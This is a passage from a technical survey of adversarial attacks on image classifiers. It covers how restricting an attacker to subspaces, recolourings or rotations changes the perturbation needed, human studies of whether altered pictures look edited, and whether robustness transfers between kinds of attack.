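An attacker who adds pixel noise to a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture chooses 150,528 numbers. An attacker who rotates the picture and shifts it horizontally and vertically chooses three, and one who changes its hue and saturation chooses two. If the attacker can only use a few random directions, a short calculation predicts how much larger the perturbation must be. Recolouring and rotation work much better than this calculation predicts, because their directions aren't random and they change pixels by large amounts.

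### The cost of a random subspace

A linear classifier with two classes gives a picture x the score f(x) = wᵀx + b, where w is a list of n weights, and the sign of the score determines the label. The gradient of the score is w everywhere, so the shortest path to the boundary is parallel to w and has ℓ2 length |f(x)|/‖w‖.

If an attacker can use only combinations of m fixed patterns, the allowed perturbations form an m-dimensional subspace. As in the three-pixel example, this restriction multiplies the length of the shortest perturbation that fools the classifier by 1/cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradient and the subspace. For a linear classifier, this holds at any distance.

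For a random subspace, symmetry gives the typical cosine. Projecting a fixed vector onto a random subspace is equivalent to projecting a random vector onto its first m coordinates. If the random vector has length 1, its n squared coordinates add up to 1, and each averages 1/n because none is special. The first m therefore add up to m/n on average. The cosine is about √(m/n), so the attacker needs a perturbation about

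√(n/m)

times as long.

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved that single draws stay close to this average unless m is very small. For a linear classifier with 1,000 classes and a random 1% of ImageNet's dimensions, the paper's formula gives a factor between 9.2 and 11.0 with a probability of about 98%. With one random direction, the range is much wider because that direction may be almost perpendicular to w.

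### Curved boundaries

The boundary between two of a network's classes can bend, and an attacker who takes a longer route has more time to notice. Fawzi and colleagues measure the bending with balls. At each point of the boundary, they take the largest ball that touches it there without crossing it, on whichever side leaves less room. The curvature κ is the reciprocal of the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary. If r is the distance from the picture to the boundary, the square-root law survives when

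κr ≤ 0.2 · m/n

apart from a constant that is close to 1 for large m. The attacker then needs between 0.875 and 1.45 times the forecast, again apart from constants close to 1.

The ratio m/n appears because the restricted attacker has to travel further to reach the boundary, about r√(n/m). Over a distance s, a curve departs from its tangent by about κs²/2, so under this condition the boundary departs from its tangent by no more than a tenth of r over the distance the attacker travels. If the attacker can use only 1% of the dimensions, the boundary has to be as flat as a sphere whose radius is 500 times the input's distance to the boundary.

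κ is hard to compute for a full network, so Fawzi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices, in which the decision boundary looked nearly flat except where boundaries with different classes met. More convincingly, they also tested the law directly. For each of 1,000 images per network, they drew a random subspace, searched it for the smallest perturbation that changed the label, and compared that with the smallest one in the full space. The table shows the average ratio between the two, divided by √(n/m), so 1.00 means the law predicted the average ratio exactly.

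| Network | 1/4 of the dimensions | 1/16 | 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

When perturbations were restricted to 1% of the dimensions, they had to be 10.4 times as long as in the full space to fool VGG-19, close to the forecast of 10. This is weak protection if the full-space perturbation was tiny. In one demonstration, Fawzi and colleagues allowed only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", printed at random sizes and positions. This left one dimension in 228, so the perturbation was forecast to be about 15 times as long. The perturbed photograph looked the same as the original, but the network labelled it "pineapple".

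### When the limit applies to each pixel

The restriction hinders the attacker more under an ℓ∞ budget. An attacker of the linear classifier can change each value by ε, and gains ε|wᵢ| from the i-th one. A random selection of m of the n values gives, on average, m/n of the total gain, so ε has to grow by a factor of n/m rather than √(n/m).

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, combined the two cases. For an ℓp budget, success should depend only on

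ε(m/n)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

With p = 2, q is also 2, which gives the square root, and with p = ∞, q is 1. The rule does not hold for p = 1, where a linear attacker would put the whole perturbation on the value with the largest weight. A random selection usually contains some value with a weight nearly as large, so the restriction weakens the attack only slightly.

They tested the rule with PGD on a small MNIST network, a nine-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. For each image, they selected a new random set of pixel values and ran 16 steps that changed only those values. They varied the size of the set and the budget. Their success rate includes images the network already got wrong, so for the ResNet-50 it starts at about 27%. The success curves for different set sizes lay far apart when plotted against ε but almost coincided when plotted against ε(m/n)^(1/q), for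 both ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

At a fixed budget, success fell markedly only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the values. The formula contains no such threshold. Undefended networks fail at budgets well below the usual ones, so an attacker can lose most of the effective budget before success falls much. A network trained to resist noise fails at budgets closer to the usual ones, so a milder restriction should help protect it.

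For an ImageNet picture, the forecast is as follows.

| Random dimensions | Factor in ℓ2 | Factor in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| 15,053 (10%) | 3.2 | 10 |
| 1,505 (1%) | 10 | 100 |
| 147 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 224 | 50,176 |
| 2 | 274 | 75,264 |

The last column holds only if the attacker controls a random set of single pixel values. Patterns that cover the whole picture are much more effective. Suppose the attacker has one random pattern that raises or lowers every value by ε. Most of the individual effects cancel, leaving a total effect of typically about ε‖w‖. If the weights follow a bell curve, the full attack has about 310 times the effect of this pattern and about 150,000 times the effect of changing one average pixel value. Recolourings and rotations also cover the whole picture, so the ℓ∞ column greatly overstates their disadvantage.

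### Why recolouring and rotation escape the forecast

On CIFAR-10, an attack restricted to two random dimensions should need a perturbation 39 times larger in ℓ2 norm than an attack that can change every pixel freely. Yet adjusting just two numbers, one for hue and one for saturation, reduced a network's accuracy from 93.6% to 5.7%.

Much of the explanation is that recolouring and warping make large changes to pixel values. Suppose noise of ℓ2 length 0.2 is enough to fool some ImageNet network. An attacker restricted to two random directions would need a length of about 55, or a typical change of 0.14 (36/255) to every value. A noise attacker limited to changes of 4/255 can't reach that length, but someone who recolours the picture can. Turning pure red into pure blue changes two of a pixel's three values by 1, and doing so across the whole picture gives a length of 317. Even the two-degree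 tilt of the plain horizon had a length of 29, and real photographs have many more edges to move. Recolouring and warping could therefore often reach the length that random directions require.

Structured attacks don't move an image in random directions, so the number of dimensions they search doesn't by itself determine how well the model is protected. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, trained a network on artificial inputs of 100 numbers in which only one direction carried information about the class. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along that direction, 27.9 within a random three-dimensional subspace, and 102 within a three-dimensional subspace perpendicular to it. The last two distances differ almost fourfold, although the attacker has three dimensions in both cases.

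Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found the same kind of difference in an ImageNet ResNet-50. They sorted patterns from coarse to fine, divided them into groups of equal dimension, and searched within each group for the smallest perturbation that fooled the model. Coarse patterns needed much smaller perturbations than fine ones, but the difference disappeared when they used random patterns. The distances were more even on CIFAR-10. A gentle tint across a whole picture is about as coarse as a pattern can be, and colour often helps to identify an object, so tinting is a plausible direction for finding a nearby decision boundary.

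Rotations and shifts also follow curves that can span more dimensions than there are parameters, so counting parameters understates how much of pixel space the attacker can reach. For example, moving the horizon in the picture of the sea by 24 pixels changes 24 rows, and each row's change is perpendicular to all the others, so changing a single number moves the picture through 24 dimensions.

### Subspaces that follow the gradients

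Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced the number of dimensions with the cosine. They call a subspace adversarially viable if its cosine with the gradient is at least some value α for most images. For a two-class network whose gradient is strong and changes smoothly, they prove that within a certain range of ℓ2 budgets ε, the subspace fools the network on at least the share of images with

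margin ≤ αε/2

minus an allowance for images with a poor cosine or a weak gradient. The margin is the score divided by the length of its gradient, which is the distance to the boundary if the score is linear. They count changes in the network's own label and ignore the true one.

A random subspace has a cosine of about √(m/n), which gives the earlier law again. It needs a quarter of all dimensions to reach a cosine of 0.5, or 37,632 for an ImageNet picture. An attacker who can compute gradients for a sample of images can do better by finding the few patterns that account for most of the variation in the gradients' directions. If those patterns account for 90% of it, then by the theorem at most 13% of images have a cosine below 0.5, however few patterns there are.

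Their experiments used small networks with 784 inputs, including one trained to tell the digit 0 from 8. A single pattern dominated the gradients of 1,000 examples. When they added it to other examples, the share that changed label rose quickly with the perturbation budget. A pattern that works on many images is called a universal adversarial perturbation. Such patterns are probably more likely in networks with two classes, because all their gradients concern the same boundary, whereas ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

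Small random subspaces can be enough to fool ImageNet classifiers too. Dohmatob and colleagues cite SimBA, an attack that uses only a model's outputs. It succeeded more than 98.6% of the time while changing as few as 1,665 random coordinates, about 1.1% of the total. The ℓ2 forecast for that many coordinates is a factor of only 9.5. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) argues that the best perturbations are inherently low-rank, meaning that they can be built from a small number of patterns. If so, an attacker who finds the right patterns loses very little by searching only combinations of them.

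Dohmatob and colleagues also prove a more extreme result for classes that fill a region of pixel space evenly. If the region is a ball in 150,528 dimensions, moving its points by 2% of the radius in any one direction puts more than 99.9% of them outside. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) points out that real image classes are strongly localised instead of filling space evenly, which violates the assumptions of such proofs, but its experiments still show that classifiers are easier to fool on larger pictures. On one dataset, the average squared change per pixel value needed to change the label fell by a factor of 15 as the resolution rose from 64 to 400, so the typical change to each value became about four times smaller.

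### Counting face attributes

In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019) varied the number of parameters in a family of realistic image edits. They used networks that edit a photograph of a face according to a few sliders, such as age or eyeglasses, and adjusted the sliders using gradients passed back through the editing network. They attacked a gender classifier with 99.7% accuracy on 500 random test images, including any it already got wrong.

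| Editing network | Sliders | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fader Network | Eyeglasses | 52% |
| Fader Network | Age | 35% |
| Fader Network | Nose shape | 14% |
| Fader Network | Three at once, three different sets | 1–3% |
| Three Fader Networks in a row | Eyeglasses, age, nose shape | 18% |
| AttGAN | Five | 70.4% |
| AttGAN | The same five and eyebrows | 39.4% |

Within one kind of editing network, more sliders generally helped the attacker, as Joshi and colleagues conclude. But the choice of slider and network mattered at least as much. Nose shape alone did far more damage than five sliders in AttGAN. The chain of three networks did slightly less damage than nose shape alone, although its attacker could have left the other two sliders unmoved, so the gradient search must have missed better settings. The search also missed better settings in AttGAN with five sliders, where taking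 the worst of ten random settings reduced accuracy further, to 32.8%.

To isolate the effect of dimension, they made artificial 10 × 10 pixel images and added perturbations from subspaces of different sizes. Accuracy fell steadily as the dimension grew. They also proved an upper limit on the error under attack for a linear classifier and two classes with bell-shaped distributions. This limit uses the number of attributes in place of the number of pixels.

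Joshi and colleagues report that their face edits changed pixels by an ℓ∞ distance of up to 1.74, on a scale where the full range from black to white is 2. When they gave pixel attacks the same limit, PGD left 26.2% accuracy, compared with 1% for their own best attack. This comparison is weak evidence about which kind of attack is stronger, because a limit of 1.74 lets an attacker replace a face with almost any picture. A well-tuned PGD should therefore have reduced accuracy to nearly zero, as the Carlini–Wagner attack did.

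### An ellipsoid in place of a subspace

Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Frame the adversary*, kept all the dimensions but made some directions more expensive than others. Their starting point is a Gabor frame, a collection of waves that each fade out under a smooth window. The frame contains more patterns than there are dimensions, so the patterns overlap. Let Ψ be the matrix that measures how strongly a perturbation δ matches each pattern, and let D be a diagonal matrix that gives less weight to patterns that overlap heavily with others. The attacker may use any δ with

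δᵀMδ ≤ ε², where M = Ψ*DΨ

and Ψ* is the conjugate transpose of Ψ. This set is an ellipsoid, long in the directions that M makes cheap and short in the others. Each step follows M⁻¹g, the same formula as for a penalty on pixel changes, with M as the price. If the step leaves the ellipsoid, the attacker moves to the nearest point inside.

Kouni and colleagues computed adversarial images against one network and tested them on others. They compared the results with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, and with a version of PGD that works on the picture's frequencies, both with ordinary ℓ∞ budgets. The table gives the average success rate over pairs of different networks. The definition of success doesn't exclude images that the second network got wrong even before the attack.

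| Networks | ℓ∞ budget of the other attacks | Gabor attack | AutoAttack | Frequency PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 4/255 | 74.5% | 33.6% | 32.8% |
| ImageNet, standard | 8/255 | 75.4% | 44.0% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet, defended | 4/255 | 63.4% | 30.9% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, defended | 8/255 | 63.5% | 41.6% | 39.7% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 8/255 | 96.5% | 90.1% | 74.2% |
| CIFAR-100, defended | 8/255 | 85.1% | 44.4% | 46.0% |

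The Gabor attack does best in every row. Kouni and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the ellipsoid, which they think matches sensitivities that many networks share. That explanation holds only if the attacks had comparable budgets.

### What equal volume leaves open

To set the budgets, Kouni and colleagues chose the size of the ellipsoid so that its volume equalled that of the ℓ∞ set. They took the idea from Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2020), in *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples*, who used it to compare ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. An ℓ2 ball has the same volume as an ℓ∞ set of budget ε if its radius is about

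ε√(2n/(πe))

For CIFAR-10 and ε = 0.03, this gives 0.8, close to the ℓ2 budget that researchers had already settled on by eye.

But sets of equal volume can allow perturbations of different sizes. In tests by Araujo and colleagues, ℓ∞ attacks produced perturbations between 1.7 and 2 times as long in ℓ2 as those from ℓ2 attacks that searched a set of equal volume. The two sets also hardly overlap in high dimensions. For ImageNet, the formula in their proof puts the shared part below 10⁻⁶⁴⁰ of the volume. (Their table gives a far smaller number, which doesn't follow from the formula.) Volume is so sensitive to length here that making every side of a set 1% longer multiplies its volume by about 10⁶⁵⁰.

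An ellipsoid's volume fixes only the geometric mean of its axes. If a ball is stretched tenfold in half of its dimensions and squeezed tenfold in the others, its volume stays the same. By the square-root law, an attacker who uses only the stretched dimensions loses a factor of √2 if the directions are random, but gains a factor of 10 in length, which gives about seven times the effective budget. A more uneven ellipsoid of the same volume would help the attacker even more.

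The settings for ImageNet suggest that this ellipsoid is very uneven. The pictures are 224 pixels wide and the frame's frequencies are 112 apart, which leaves only two in each direction, zero and one whose pattern changes sign at every pixel. The window is as wide as the picture. Stripes eight pixels wide match neither pattern, so their penalty under M should be small and the ellipsoid should extend far in their direction.

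The effect of a larger budget is also consistent with the Gabor attack already having more than it needed. When Kouni and colleagues doubled the budgets on standard ImageNet networks, AutoAttack's success rose by 10.4 percentage points and the Gabor attack's by only 0.9. But AutoAttack with twice the budget still did much worse than the Gabor attack with the original one. If each further doubling added another ten points, AutoAttack would need a budget of about 64/255 to catch up, and its changes to the image would be plainly visible. In the examples Kouni and colleagues show, the Gabor images kept slightly more structural similarity to the originals than the other attacks' images did, which is evidence against gross distortion.

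Kouni and colleagues don't report the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ size of their perturbations, so the advantage could come from the shape of the ellipsoid, from larger perturbations, or from both. Running all three attacks at the same ℓ2 size, and again at the same ℓ∞ size, would separate the two explanations.

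## Do people still see the same, unaltered image?

Papers often merge two tests of an altered picture: whether people give it the same label as the original, and whether they fail to notice the alteration. A picture can pass either test and fail the other.

Suppose a classifier sorts tomatoes into ripe and unripe. Recolouring a red tomato green can produce an ordinary-looking photograph of an unripe tomato. People don't notice the change, but the correct label is now "unripe", so a classifier that gives this label is right. Recolouring a cow purple has the opposite effect, because people see that the colour is wrong but still call it a cow.

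Restricting the attacker to recolouring therefore ensures that the label stays correct only if colour doesn't help to define the class. ImageNet has a class for Granny Smith apples, which are green, so a red one looks like a different variety. A recoloured rugby ball is still recognisable by its shape, but a warp can flatten it past recognition, as happened in Luo and colleagues' experiment. Viewers can also notice both kinds of alteration. A hue shift that turns the tomato green also discolours the hand holding it, and a warp can bend a door frame that viewers expect to be straight.

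### Labels after a change of colour

People usually cope well with odd colours. *Seeing eye-to-eye?* (2020) compared 63 people with three neural networks on pictures overlaid with a primary colour. The overlay lowered median accuracy from 85.71% to 80.95% for people and from 76.19% to 38.10% for the networks. The networks' drop was not statistically significant, because there were only three of them and they differed widely.

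In *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images* (2017), ten people sorted traffic signs into classes and were only slightly less accurate with negatives than with the original pictures. They had example signs in front of them, so they could match shapes and symbols and ignore the colours.

How much people rely on colour depends on the classes they have to tell apart. In *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition* (2022), 109 people classified pictures reduced to shape, texture or colour alone. They did best with shape on a dataset chosen so that shape distinguished the classes.

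None of these studies chose the colours to cause errors, so they show how people respond to typical changes rather than to the unusual ones an attacker looks for.

### Labels after an attack

*Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports tests of how people labelled altered pictures and whether they thought the pictures were real. The attacks altered pictures from StyleGAN, an image generator, by changing either its style inputs, which produced coarser changes, or its noise inputs. Three people labelled each of 4,800 altered pictures, and the majority label matched the intended class for 98.7% of the style-based pictures and 99.7% of the noise-based ones. When asked about realism, people judged 70.8% of the style-based pictures and 74.3% of the noise-based ones to be real, compared with 74.7% of StyleGAN's unaltered pictures. The attacks therefore had little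 effect on labelling or perceived realism, although the unaltered pictures were also generated rather than photographed.

The result was very different for faces. In *StyleAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) attacked networks that decide whether two photographs show the same person. Their attack, BoundStyle, changes features such as age, pose and lighting in one photograph by adjusting the internal settings of an image generator. A budget, β, limits the total change to those settings. They also gave the task to 181 people, using pictures from two collections, LFW and VGG-Face. The table shows how often people and networks recognised that both photographs showed the same person. The network figures are averages over seven undefended networks, and the attacker could see each network's gradients.

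| Budget β | People, both collections | Networks, LFW | Networks, VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | about 85% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 64.8% | 93.1% | 81.3% |
| 1.5 | 57.3% | 86.0% | 72.6% |
| 2 | 48.2% | 74.1% | 59.7% |
| 3 | 33.2% | 45.8% | 37.1% |

At every budget, people did worse than the average network on either collection. At the largest budget, they answered two thirds of the time that the photographs showed different people, so a network that gives that answer matches most human judgements.

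The comparison is inexact because the networks' decision threshold let them wrongly match 1% of different-person pairs, while people set their own standard and already missed about 15% of the unaltered pairs. Still, the smallest budget lowered people's accuracy by about 20 percentage points, more than it lowered the networks'. Shapira and colleagues call the largest budget a stress test and cite the human results as their reason for not going beyond it, but even the smallest budget often changed who people thought they were looking at.

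Some attack designers now try to protect the picture's main subject. In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) accept that strong unrestricted attacks can distort the main subject, so they add a second object, the carrier, to the background to take more of the alteration. Three people per picture chose its main subject from four labels: the true subject, the class the attacker wanted and two distractors. A majority chose the true subject in 5,398 of 5,400 pictures.

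That result doesn't establish that the classifier was wrong. In a third of the pictures, the design called for a carrier from the attacker's chosen class. If a picture shows a cat in front of a tennis ball, a classifier that answers "tennis ball" has named something in the picture. The 5,400 pictures also included some that hadn't fooled the classifier.

*Concept-based Adversarial Attack* asked five people whether two pictures showed the "same item". They were to reject excessive distortion but accept extra or missing accessories, so an attack can pass this test even when its changes are obvious.

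### How SCOOTER tested for visible alterations

Fazlija and colleagues designed SCOOTER to test whether people notice the alteration. They selected 2,966 ImageNet photographs that each showed one object and had no obvious signs of editing. All were among the photographs that the target network, a noise-trained ResNet-50, classified correctly with the most confidence.

Three of the six attacks change colours: the hue and saturation shift, cAdv and Natural Color Fool. The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, use diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. DiffAttack and ACA alter the model's internal representation of a picture. AdvPP generates new pictures that should stay close to the original in meaning while fooling the classifier.

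The online participants first had to pass a colour-vision test and pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Fazlija and colleagues also hid six attention checks in the main task and excluded anyone who failed two or more. The remaining 346 people each rated 50 untouched photographs and 50 pictures from a single attack, one at a time, on the scale from −2 (modified) to +2 (real).

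| Attack | Success against the network | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, untouched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

The network had classified every original correctly, so the success rates include only errors that the attacks caused. People rated only pictures that had fooled the network.

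The attack that fooled the network most often was also the easiest for people to notice, and the one that fooled it least often was the hardest. But DiffAttack and ACA both fooled the network more often than cAdv did, and people still found their pictures more convincing.

The visible changes differed between attacks. Natural Color Fool often put strong colours across the whole picture, while cAdv left distinct patches. DiffAttack smoothed textures unnaturally and damaged written text, and AdvPP sharpened edges and deformed backgrounds. ACA effectively produced new pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals, so some may no longer have matched their original labels.

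The untouched photographs' ratings also varied, averaging 1.03 among people who saw them mixed with Natural Color Fool's pictures but only 0.59 among those who saw them mixed with AdvPP's. Subtler alterations seem to have made people doubt real photographs too. The gap between altered and untouched pictures within each experiment is therefore a better guide than the rating of the altered pictures alone.

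### The equivalence test

An ordinary significance test assumes that altered and untouched pictures receive the same average rating. A study that is too small or too noisy may fail to reject this assumption even when people can tell the difference, so an attack could seem imperceptible because the study was poor.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Let Δ be the average rating of the untouched pictures minus that of the altered ones. To pass an attack, the data must rule out two possibilities:

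- Δ is below −0.2, so the altered pictures look more real by more than the margin.
- Δ is above 0.2, so the untouched pictures look more real by more than the margin.

Each possibility gets its own one-sided test, and an attack passes only if both p-values are below 0.05. The data easily ruled out the first possibility for all six attacks, but none passed because the p-value for the second was always 1.000.

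The p-values here are strong evidence that the gap exceeds 0.2. These one-sided p-values are close to 1, so the same test in the opposite direction would give values close to 0. Failing the equivalence test wouldn't be enough to prove that people can tell the pictures apart, since a small study could also fail.

Fazlija and colleagues based the margin on their first three experiments. They simulated 50 million random groups of 50 participants for each attack and found that the average rating of the untouched photographs varied by up to about 0.2 either way. The margin therefore reflects how much ratings fluctuate between groups, and is a poor guide to how large a difference would matter to a viewer. A wider margin would hardly have helped the attacks, though, because even AdvPP's gap was more than five times the margin used.

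A seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA, also failed. It searches for the smallest change that fools a group of other networks, without access to the target. It fooled the target on only 3.6% of the photographs, and another 50 people rated the pictures that did fool it −0.52 on average, compared with 0.49 for untouched ones.

### What the robust network may have changed

An attacker usually has to alter a picture more to fool a network trained against noise than to fool an ordinary one. Fazlija and colleagues chose such a network to make the test more demanding. They also used photographs that the network classified with high confidence, which probably made even larger changes necessary. They noticed that Natural Color Fool and cAdv produced more obvious colours than in the original papers' examples, and suggest that this was due either to the network's robustness or to a favourable choice of examples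 in those papers.

cAdv shows how much may depend on the set-up. In the user study by Bhattad and colleagues, people preferred the cAdv picture to its original almost half the time. Having the original to compare with should have made the alteration easier to spot. But those pictures only had to fool an ordinary network, and the viewers had only three seconds.

To check whether their findings were specific to one network, Fazlija's team tried the same pictures on four ordinary networks. They found almost no relation between how real a picture looked and how many of the four it fooled. But every picture had been made to fool the robust network, so the check doesn't show how real the pictures would look if they were made to fool an easier target. Repeating the study with pictures computed against an ordinary ResNet-50 would answer this.

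A smaller study also found DiffAttack less conspicuous. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes a test in which eight people judged single pictures as original or modified. They called 57.0% of DiffAttack's pictures original, compared with 91.5% of clean pictures. The clean pictures are a more useful baseline than the 50% chance level the paper gives, because DiffAttack's pictures would have scored about as high as clean ones if its changes were imperceptible.

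Fazlija's participants were also unusually alert. Their instructions described common kinds of editing and told them to count unnatural colours as modifications, and half of the pictures they rated were altered. Someone scrolling past the same pictures would probably notice less.

Finally, the participants rated how natural the pictures looked but did not name what they saw, so the study didn't test label preservation, the first condition in Fazlija's own definition. The results show that the pictures looked edited, but many may still have shown the same object.

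### Automatic scores

Many papers use automatic measures of image quality instead of human viewers. Fazlija and colleagues applied eight such measures to the six attacks. For each measure, they gave the best attack five points, the second-best four, and so on down to zero, then added up the points. The table lists the attacks from the highest human rating to the lowest.

| Attack | Mean human rating | Combined automatic score (higher is better) | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Pictures scored, approximately |
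|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 17 | 1,865 | 240 |
| Hue and saturation shift | −1.06 | 21 | 1,329 | 420 |
| ACA | −1.16 | 11 | 793 | 1,270 |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | 21 | 696 | 1,340 |
| cAdv | −1.67 | 19 | 548 | 910 |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.69 | 31 | 147 | 2,730 |

People found Natural Color Fool the least convincing, but the combined score put it far ahead of the other attacks. The score put AdvPP and ACA last, though people rated both among the best three. The Fréchet distance, which uses a neural network's features to compare two collections of pictures, ranked all six attacks in the exact reverse of the human order.

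The number of pictures probably explains part of this reversal. Estimates of the Fréchet distance tend to be too high for small collections, and an attack that rarely succeeds leaves few pictures to score. Apart from cAdv, the distances fall as the collections grow. Two of the other measures, recall and coverage, also favour larger collections, because they count how many real photographs have an altered picture close to them. The attacks may therefore have scored better partly because they fooled the network more often.

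The kernel distance, which in its usual form is less prone to this bias, ranked the hue and saturation shift first and AdvPP second. People also rated those two highest, so not every automatic measure reversed the human order.

Measures that compare each altered picture with its original avoid the problem of collection size, but they did poorly too. Of the 15 that Fazlija's team tested, TOPIQ, a learned measure of image quality, agreed with people most consistently. Its rank correlation with their ratings, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.46 for the hue and saturation shift and 0.27 for DiffAttack. It was no higher than 0.14 for the other four attacks, and slightly negative for one of them, cAdv.

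The 15 measures included SSIM and LPIPS, which Chen et al. and Laidlaw and Feizi used in place of human viewers. Neither score is good evidence that people would miss the change. This also matters for training methods that use such measures to limit an attack.

A picture can also keep its meaning despite a low similarity score. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) describes changing pixels in pictures of exercises to stop students from getting the answers from AI. The average SSIM was only 0.58, but when people compared the altered and original pictures, 97.8% of those who gave a definite answer said that both contained the same content for answering the question.

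GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that can interpret pictures, came closer to the human ratings when Fazlija's team gave it essentially the same task. It rated between 89% and 95% of the pictures from the three colour attacks and DiffAttack negatively, but only 61% of ACA's and 29% of AdvPP's. The team suggests using it as a first screen, because rating 2,966 pictures this way would cost about $5, compared with about $293 for a study with people.

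*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) presents an attack that edits pictures according to written instructions, including changes of colour and material. The attack includes a verifier that compares the main subject of the edited picture with a description of the original. For the tomatoes, this check would keep the label correct only if the description included their red colour.

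## Does robustness to one kind of change carry over to another?

Training a network against pixel noise helps it resist recolourings and warps that alter each pixel only slightly. It helps little against rotations and large shifts of hue, and sometimes makes them more damaging. For example, noise-trained networks resisted ReColorAdv's small colour changes much better than unrestricted shifts of hue. Training on warps gives some protection against noise, but training on rotations gives almost none. Researchers have had partial success in making networks resist many kinds of change at once.

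### Training on one attack and testing on another

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes. They trained each network against one of eight attacks and tested it on the others. Three of the attacks add noise with a limited ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm, and a fourth, Elastic, warps the picture with a smoothed flow field. The other four were new. JPEG alters the numbers that a JPEG file uses to store a picture, Fog and Snow add simulated weather, and Gabor covers the picture with striped patterns. None of the eight attacks recolours the picture.

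Some attacks are much stronger than others, so raw accuracies are hard to compare. Kang and colleagues therefore chose six sizes for each attack, from nearly harmless to severe, and added up a network's accuracies at those sizes. They divided this total by the sum of the best accuracies achieved by training on the same attack, then multiplied by 100. A network that scores 100 does as well as networks trained on the attack itself. The last column of the table averages the scores for the six attacks other than ℓ∞ and ℓ2 noise.

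| Training attack | Accuracy, no attack | ℓ∞ noise | ℓ2 noise | Six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255, and ℓ2, 9.4 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 87.3 | 50.8 |

Increasing the strength of ℓ∞ training up to 4/255 helped against every attack. Beyond 8/255, it improved resistance to ℓ∞ noise but reduced resistance to the other attacks. Someone who tested only with ℓ∞ noise would have picked the network trained at 16/255, although it did worse on the six other attacks than the one trained at 4/255.

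Kang and colleagues conclude that existing defences provide little robustness to attacks that the defender didn't foresee, but their scores are better than that suggests. Moderate ℓ∞ training tripled the average score for the six other attacks, and ℓ2 training improved the score for every attack except Fog. However, the protection depended on the size of the change. A network trained on ℓ2 noise seemed to resist small warps well but failed on large ones.

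Robustness carried over less well in the other direction, from warps to ℓ∞ noise. A network trained on warps with displacements of up to 8 pixels scored 91 against warps and 31 against the noise. A score of 31 means that its accuracy averaged about 19% over the six noise sizes, compared with about 60% from training on the noise itself. An undefended network averaged about 4%.

Kang and colleagues also trained a network on two attacks together, using whichever version of each picture had the higher loss. With ℓ∞ noise of 4/255 and warps of up to 2 pixels, the network scored 68 against noise and 63 against warps, four or five points below networks trained on one attack alone. When they doubled both limits, the scores were 35 and 65, compared with about 83 and 81 for networks trained on one attack alone.

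AugMix gave a ResNet-50 some protection without using any attacks in training. It blends several randomly altered copies of each training picture, and it raised the network's average score on the six other attacks from 13.2 to 23.2 and its score against warps from 24.9 to 38.8. It also slightly raised accuracy on unaltered pictures.

### A toy model in which noise and rotation conflict

Joint training might fall short because it is difficult to do well. But the two goals can also be incompatible, whatever the training method. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove this in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* for an artificial classification problem with two equally common labels, y = +1 and y = −1.

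Each input has one strong feature, x₀, and d weak features, x₁ to x_d, laid out on a grid like pixels. All of them are random numbers that follow bell curves:

x₀ has mean y and standard deviation 1/α

x₁, …, x_d have mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d

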